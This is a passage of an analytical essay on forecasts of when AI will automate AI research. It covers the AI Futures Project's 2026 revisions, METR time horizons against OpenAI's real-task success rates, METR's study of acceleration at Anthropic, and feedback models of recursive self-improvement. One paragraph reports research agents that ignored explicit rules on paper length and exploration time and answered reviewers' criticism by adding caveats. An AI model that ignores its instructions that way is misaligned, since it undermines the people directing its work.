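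Kwa's date isn't directly comparable with one for the automated coder, but it is a useful check. A model with pessimistic assumptions about full automation and no superexponential time horizon still gave a date within seven years.

### April 2026: a faster trend

The table shows how the medians changed. The forecasters switched milestones in November, so the table also includes their August views on the superhuman AI researcher.

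| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April the forecasters switched to METR's TH1.1 suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one.

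The new doubling time probably accounts for most of the change in the forecast. In the simplified calculation above, with *d* at 0.9, cutting the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings the automated coder forward by 11 months. Cutting the required horizon to one year then brings it forward by less than two more months. With *d* at 1, the first change brings it forward by 20 months and the second by six. Lifland's median also moved by a year and a half or more, although the AI Futures Project mentions no change to his required horizon.

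So the April revision was based much more on data than the December one. METR's trend since 2023 had a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, which is between the two forecasters' new estimates. They still had to use judgement, since they could have chosen the much faster trend since 2024 or the slower one since 2019. Less formal evidence also influenced them, such as the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

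### August 2026: uplift and revenue

By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. The update adds two other ways of setting the effective compute an automated coder needs, and gives the most weight to coding uplift.

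A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, which measures the gain. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

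5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The required level matters less here than it does for time horizons. Using the full model's central figure of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months, and most of the uncertainty is about the current level.

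The low end of the uplift range in a METR study was 1.04, but METR thought the study was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview in April. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an estimate by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt that the real gain in labour productivity was about 1.6-fold, and says the AI Futures team held a similar view. He notes that engineers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

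The growth rate comes from the same kind of survey. Employees reported an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. The forecasters argue that exaggeration wouldn't affect the growth rate unless it had increased over time. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so the change in method could explain some of the growth. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months partly reflects the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

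A reader of the update raised a more basic objection, that no speedup, however large, proves AIs could work without programmers. Under Kwa's formula, uplift can reach 20-fold while people still do 5% of the work. If AIs can't do that 5% at all, a company without programmers would get nothing done. The full model avoids this problem by estimating when AIs could handle every coding task, but the estimate depends on an assumed distribution of task difficulty. If a few tasks are much harder than the rest, uplift could be very high for years before the automated coder arrived.

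The second new anchor is the annualised revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they think a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown 10x a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used 5x to 7x a year.

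All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three anchors, which also share one set of projections for compute and staff. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters, and they admit they may have been unconsciously biased.

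Kokotajlo also moved his date a month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027. An earlier version of this comparison gave 65%, and the blog Second Thoughts criticised it for relying mostly on indirect measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift itself was only 17% of the predicted level.

The August revision changed the method more than the dates. Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five, so they were still more than two years apart, as in December. Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029. His parameters implied a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

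The model now also simulates the training run of the leading company's next AI system, because better algorithms don't improve an AI until someone uses them to train one. This makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. The forecasters also made explicit that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government restriction or a voluntary pause could delay the milestone without making the forecast wrong.

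### November 2026: a surprise for the model

The next revision came less than three months later. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its AI progress was about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

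The forecasters converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI. METR's central figure for the total was 1.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, so the calculation is approximately

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

In August, the chance of a speedup this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The AI 2027 scenario reaches that speedup around April 2027. In three months, the project's assessment had changed from reality being behind the scenario to reality being five months ahead of it on this measure.

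The forecasters used several methods to get from the speedup to a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
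| Extending the labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

A sixth method, a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, also points to 2027, provided that better software can keep AI progress accelerating without more chips.

The February date is the least convincing because it comes from the small share of simulations that matched the new evidence, and those combine unusual parameter values. In the typical selected simulation, AIs already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the model failed to predict the speedup because its structure is wrong, the selected simulations may be no better a guide than the ones the forecasters discarded. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because the two points together imply slower growth than most of the selected simulations had. The forecasters looked into why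 the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives 2027 even though it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating. It doesn't use METR's estimate of how much AI contributed. However, it depends on how good the AIs' taste already is and how much it still has to improve, and the forecasters have far less data on taste than on coding.

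The evidence for the two parts of the 1.7 figure also differs in quality. METR published the benchmark trend behind the overall acceleration, but the 80% share is a guess, and Anthropic had much of the supporting evidence removed from the public report. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the speedup would be 1.45-fold. METR also said a total of 1.3 wouldn't surprise it. In that case, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speedup would be 1.24-fold. The November revision therefore started from data, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the judgement of both METR and the forecasters.

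Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, a bigger change than either of the year's earlier revisions. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months and forecasters could have used those accounts sooner. Naam, by contrast, cites data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents there handle much shorter tasks than the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply,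 and that the gap is growing.

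## Test tasks compared with real research work

Before September 2026, forecasters mostly had to guess how well agents handle the work that AI researchers give them. OpenAI then published agents' success rates on requests from its own researchers, followed by a longer series in November. On this work, agents are reliable only at much shorter tasks than METR's horizons suggest. How far this should push back the forecast dates depends on why the results differ and whether the gap is growing.

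### OpenAI's measurements

METR writes tasks and times people on them, whereas OpenAI looked at tasks its researchers had already given to coding agents. According to its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases into categories, to judge whether each task had succeeded. The company grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed some of the work that is hardest to judge.

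A success in the September report didn't mean that the agent had worked alone. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that some of this improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. The success rate would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it, and fall if they delegated more ambitious tasks. The September report found that people were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, so the figures could understate the agents' improvement.

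Success also varied a lot by type of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
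| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

A coding task ranks last, which is surprising because many forecasts assume that AI will master coding before the rest of research. Task length may explain part of this. The odds of success are about 11 times higher for monitoring than for inference code. On a typical METR curve, that gap corresponds to the difference between a task that takes a person 15 minutes and one that takes nearly three hours. Checking on a run may well be that much quicker than changing a serving system.

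Researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In October the median researcher's daily agent usage was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. According to Infobae, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

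Heavy use isn't evidence of autonomy, though. An agent that fails half the time is still worth using if checking its work takes much less time than doing it. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work sometimes needs substantial correction, so checking can be laborious too. As of August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that these data contradict both METR's chart and the forecasts based on it. He also uses a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. He puts the 80% success time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

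For comparison, he uses the ECI to estimate what horizons METR's tests would give. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. He estimates about nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real-work horizons. The AI 2027 scenario's figure is too high by a factor of more than 100.

Naam rightly uses the same success rate on both sides of the comparison, but his test horizons are estimates converted from ECI scores. In METR's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April, about 12 times OpenAI's October figure. Some of the difference between 12 and 33 should come from models improving between April and October, but some could be conversion error.

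The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's two groups of tasks are centred on about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale, and their October success rates were 46% and 35% respectively. A logistic curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and 13 minutes. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of nine hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 35 to 53 hours, which is 16 to 24 times OpenAI's figure.

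METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times experts who are new to a project, who can therefore be many times slower than its regular maintainers. OpenAI's September report mentions only the time "a human" would take. If its estimates assume someone who already knows the company's code, a task that METR would rate at ten hours might be rated at one. Naam accepts that this could explain a tenfold gap, which would leave a factor of about three unexplained at 80% success and about two at 50%.

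The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between real work and test tasks. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, involve other people and have goals that change partway through. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gave similar reasons for expecting models' performance on real work to lag behind their test results. For example, models can write a reasonable email in seconds, but people still write their own because the model doesn't know what happened in last week's meeting or what the sender wants.

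This makes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests questionable for predicting when agents could run training autonomously. Removing those requests is fair when comparing a model's skill on real work with its skill on METR's tasks. But an agent in charge of a training run would have to interpret unclear instructions, so the shorter, unadjusted horizon is more relevant.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania reproduces Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's trend, the ECI and RE-Bench as evidence for short timelines. The chart is good evidence that the level of METR's horizons doesn't carry over to real work, but much weaker evidence about how fast models will improve at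 real work.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's most important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. Google's data cover only one period and can't show a change, so the claim depends on four months of data from OpenAI.

OpenAI's March figures provide a rough check over a longer period. The table compares the growth predicted by Naam's ECI rule with the growth estimated by fitting a logistic curve to each month's two success rates. The prediction uses Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier and OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points, which comes from a different mix of benchmarks.

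| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| Growth in test horizons predicted from the ECI | | | 3.1 to 3.8 times |

At 80% success, performance on real work improved much more slowly than the tests would predict, which is consistent with Naam. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's trends of 3.6 to 4.3 months. Over the seven months, the gap between test tasks and real work would have grown by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at 50% success and 2.4 to 2.9 at 80%.

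The two results differ because the October curve is flatter, which puts its 80% point further below its 50% point. Agents had improved most on the longer tasks, so doubling a task's length reduced the odds of success by only 37% in October, compared with 50% in March.

The 80% figures are much less reliable because they extrapolate to tasks of about 15 minutes from data on tasks of two hours or more. Rounding in the published percentages could shift each figure by several minutes, enough to account for the whole increase from 13 to 16 minutes. Naam's own estimate of slow growth uses OpenAI's monthly series, so it doesn't depend on this calculation, but the changes in what researchers delegate affect it too.

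Uneven progress could also keep the 80% horizon short. Suppose agents succeed at one half of short tasks every time and at the other half 25% of the time. Their overall success rate on short tasks is about 63%, and it can rise only if they improve at the second half. The 80% horizon would stay very short until agents improved at their weakest kinds of work, and then it could grow quickly.

Commenters on Ho's essay had predicted both patterns before OpenAI published any results. One, who appears to be METR's Thomas Kwa, expected realistic tasks to be harder for AI by a constant factor, but expected performance on them to improve at a similar rate. Another expected slower improvement on tests that track economic value more closely. The 50% results are closer to the first prediction, and the 80% results are closer to the second.

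A better test would run old and new models on the same sample of past requests, using the same human time estimates. That would remove the effect of researchers changing what they delegate. OpenAI could probably do this more easily than METR could write and time a new set of month-long tasks.

### Tasks that require judgement

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that researchers chose to give agents. Agents that run frontier training at the design level would also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, and there is much less evidence on how well they do this.

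METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some work of this kind. One task was to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

Both findings can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence. A design can be coherent and relevant without being good enough for METR to spend weeks building it. For a forecast, the improvement over a year matters more than the lack of useful designs. But the ratings don't show how far above the bar a useful design would be, so nobody can extrapolate them to a date.

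In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Reinforcement learning may also help less with such work, because the value of a new research direction can take months to become clear.

A study from July 2026 tested agents on whole research projects. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the questions to agents, which couldn't look up the answers online. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use to produce its own paper. The original researchers reviewed both of the agents' papers and clearly rejected them.

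The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering but showed poor judgement. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them because of results from poor or synthetic data. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to the findings instead of looking for a better approach. They finished with over half of the budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

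In a frontier training run, the first of these mistakes could be very expensive. A good idea can fail in a small experiment for reasons that have nothing to do with the idea, and a research lead who drops it at once may never find out. Some of the other failures look easier to fix. The agents ignored explicit rules on paper length and on how long to spend exploring, which a better scaffold could enforce. (One reader of the study pointed out that budgeting time and deciding when to ask for reviews are properties of the whole system, not just the model.)

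Two papers are too few to give a success rate. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that its writers already had a well-known position in this debate, and they recruited collaborators with different views to reduce the risk of bias. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failure wasn't specific to one company's model. Repeating the study with new models every few months would provide the trend that forecasters need.

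Anthropic's R&D Automation Index suggests much faster progress. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while a logistic curve reaches 90% by about February 2027.

But people still supervised Claude on the work it led, so it wasn't doing that work autonomously. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Any figure for AI's share of research depends heavily on how a company counts the work. OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August, so by hours alone they were doing 76% of its research, while they still failed at most tasks longer than two hours. If agents take on a lot of work that nobody would have bothered to do before, their share rises without making people any less necessary.

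### From the gap to a delay

The simplest way to include the gap in a forecast is to treat it as a fixed lag. If agents' time horizons are shorter on real tasks than on test tasks by a constant factor *k*, progress on real work follows the same trend but arrives log₂ *k* doublings later.

| Gap (*k*) | Delay with a 110-day doubling time | Delay with a 131-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 months | 15 months |
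| 20 | 16 months | 19 months |
| 33 | 18 months | 22 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 29 months |

Even a hundredfold gap delays the date by only two to two and a half years. If the gap is a fixed lag, Naam's data are a good reason to move a forecast from 2027 to 2029, but not to 2040.

A shallower slope has a much larger effect because the delay it causes keeps growing. The next table starts from the October horizons on OpenAI's tasks and shows when agents would reach a horizon of one work-month (167 hours) on such tasks.

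| Success rate | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 days, as on METR's new suite | August 2028 |
| 50% | 153 days, OpenAI's own trend at 50% | May 2029 |
| 80% | 110 days | July 2029 |
| 80% | 153 days | September 2030 |
| 80% | 19 months, OpenAI's own trend at 80% | 2041 |

The 2041 date deserves little weight because it is based on a three-minute improvement that could be a rounding error. But if progress at 80% success is that slow, agents could be useful assistants for many years without becoming reliable enough to work alone on long projects.

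The evidence slightly favours a fixed lag, or a slope only a little shallower. The 50% trend is the best-supported result in OpenAI's data, and it is close to METR's. Jurkovic's earlier comparison of METR's messier and tidier tasks also found a lag, of 7 to 15 months. However, all of this evidence comes from tasks much shorter than a work-month, and the judgement tasks have no comparable trend.

Forecasters also have to avoid adjusting twice for the gap between test tasks and real work. Lifland's required horizon in the AI 2027 forecast already included a 20-fold allowance for METR's tidier tasks and slower testers. Raising that allowance to Naam's 33-fold would push the forecast date back by only about three months, at a doubling time of 131 days.

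Chan and colleagues project that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. At their doubling time of about three months, a 33-fold gap would delay this by 15 months, to autumn 2029, unless they have already allowed for the gap.

Forecasts based on uplift don't need this correction, because people can discard an agent's failures and keep its successes. A company can therefore speed up its research a lot with agents it wouldn't trust to run a training programme. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, in the same period that OpenAI's agents were failing at most tasks of four to eight hours.

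At the execution level, where people design the run and agents carry it out, a forecaster may not need to convert METR's time horizons. OpenAI's success rate for launching training runs measures part of that job directly, and later figures measured the same way would show how quickly agents are improving at it.

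## AI speeding up its own development

Trends fitted to past data mostly reflect how fast human researchers worked. If AI is now speeding up research, dates extrapolated from those trends are too late, unless bottlenecks elsewhere in the process cancel the speedup.

### Why faster coding has a limited effect

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four weeks writing code, three waiting for experiments to run, and three deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so research goes 1.56 times as fast. In general, if coding takes up a share *s* of the time and AI speeds it up by a factor *u*,

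research speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *u*).

The effect on overall AI progress is smaller still. The AI 2027 forecasters assume that better algorithms account for half of that progress, which would make it only (1.56 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.28, times as fast.

| Coding uplift | Length of project | Research speedup | Speedup in AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 weeks | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 7 weeks | 1.43 | 1.21 |
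| 10 | 6.4 weeks | 1.56 | 1.28 |
| Unlimited | 6 weeks | 1.67 | 1.33 |

If AI made coding ten times faster, a milestone two years away would arrive about five months sooner. Making coding instantaneous would save less than one additional month.

The example probably understates the gain, because it assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code. When code takes less effort to write, researchers write more of it, including tools and extra analyses they would have skipped before. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 post in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers an uplift of more than 2. In the example, a researcher's output could not rise that much, however large the coding uplift.

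### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the study behind the AI Futures Project's latest revision. It had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, along with data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

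METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year the company had made as much progress on benchmarks as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

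Part of this result comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model, had put the speedup at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise didn't change.

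METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, partly by ruling out other explanations, including faster growth in training compute. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but couldn't explain why it lasted, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. The timing also fits AI being the main cause, because the speedup began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

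The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic also attributed the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, to human research. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it had interviewed the people responsible, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. These accounts are compatible with the 80% estimate only if AI's contribution grew quickly during 2026, which METR believes happened.

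The AI Futures Project attributes a 1.7-fold speedup to AI, which exceeds the 1.33-fold limit in the coding example. So either AI also helps with the rest of research or the example's assumptions are too restrictive. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked.

Employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In METR's wider survey of 349 technical workers (summarised in its *Featured Research*), the median self-reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and METR doubted even that. But individuals can gain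 much more than the company as a whole, as the coding example shows.

Most of the speedup came from AI assisting people, which fits Sam McCandlish's summary that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. So the study is good evidence that AI can make autonomous training arrive sooner, but it also shows that Anthropic's models had not reached the design level in October.

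Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to McCandlish, whose explanation ETV Bharat reproduces, the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to rely on the judgement of METR's team, whose members disagreed on some points.

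### Challenges to the estimate

Toby Ord attributes part of the rise in benchmark scores to Mythos's much larger training run, since larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. If the fit allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic left in the report. Ord's objection is reasonable given the public evidence, but outsiders can't tell how well the rest of the analysis answers it.

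METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a factor of about two. That consistency makes a statistical fluke less likely, but the checks don't address two problems with the comparison. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. METR acknowledges the second problem, which is that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making later progress look faster by comparison.

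Anthropic's speedup also looks smaller when METR compares the company with its rivals instead of its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests. Catching up could probably explain only part of the result. To produce a 1.9-fold rise by catching up alone, Anthropic would have had to start almost 11 months behind the frontier and finish level with it, assuming it had previously improved at the same pace as the frontier. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a longer METR time horizon than GPT-5, so such a large deficit is unlikely.

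Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. The company has a safety threshold that is met when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, it said progress had sped up less than twofold and its models had not reached the threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5. METR got 1.97 when it analysed Anthropic's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours.

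The difference between these estimates is small compared with METR's confidence interval, which extends well below and well above two. The difference matters mainly because Anthropic attached obligations to the threshold. In a later filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reportedly stated that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is the situation the November study describes.

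### Acceleration without feedback

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted the capabilities of models released in the next six months.

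Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, fit those three best. Scores jumped as soon as reasoning models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as before. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, or because Epoch had too little data from before reasoning models.

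A speedup as large as the one METR found at Anthropic had already happened in 2024, and Epoch links it to new training methods. Several other curves, including some that keep accelerating, predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch's test can't determine the exact growth rate. Epoch published the test in April 2026, before Anthropic trained the three internal models in METR's study, and did not examine whether AI assistance contributed to the speedup.

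The best ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, with no sign of a second industry-wide speedup to match Anthropic's. Unreleased models may explain the difference, because a company's internal progress can speed up months before public scores show it. If so, public scores should rise faster as companies release those models.

### Whether the feedback compounds

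A doubling of the pace could be a one-time change, or it could lead to further doublings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the feedback would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or compute.

Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each of these effects has an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three:

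(algorithms from research effort) × (research effort from capability) × (capability from algorithms).

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The first term already accounts for improvements getting harder to find. To estimate it, the researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, which includes both people and compute. Efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so they use ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

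They use 6.5 for the third term, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the ECI. The threshold for the middle term is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15, and each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet it. They estimate from engineers' reported uplift that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

The strength of the loop is then about 0.6. A 10% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by 10%, which leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%, or two and a half times the original gain. The gains shrink with each round, but they would grow if the strength were above 1.

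This is consistent with METR's result, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot while a company keeps adding people and chips.

The threshold is very uncertain, as changing one input at a time shows:

| Change to the inputs | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x | 7% |
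| Research effort grows 5x a year instead of 3x | 23% |
| A tenfold efficiency gain adds 10 ECI points instead of 15 | 23% |

The second row uses the highest estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which would put the 9% figure above the threshold. The third row is also plausible. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may be growing much faster than 3x a year. The 9% figure is also rough because it comes from self-reports, and the researchers think it has been rising.

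The return to research is the most disputed input. In older fields such as agriculture and semiconductors, improvements have become so much harder to find that steady progress requires more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return in three areas of AI research. Using those values instead of 1 would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13% per point, so an estimate of 9% could be above or below the threshold.

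Chan and colleagues also estimate that once AI had automated all of AI research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if returns stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way. They believe current productivity gains are still below the threshold for such an explosion but probably approaching it.

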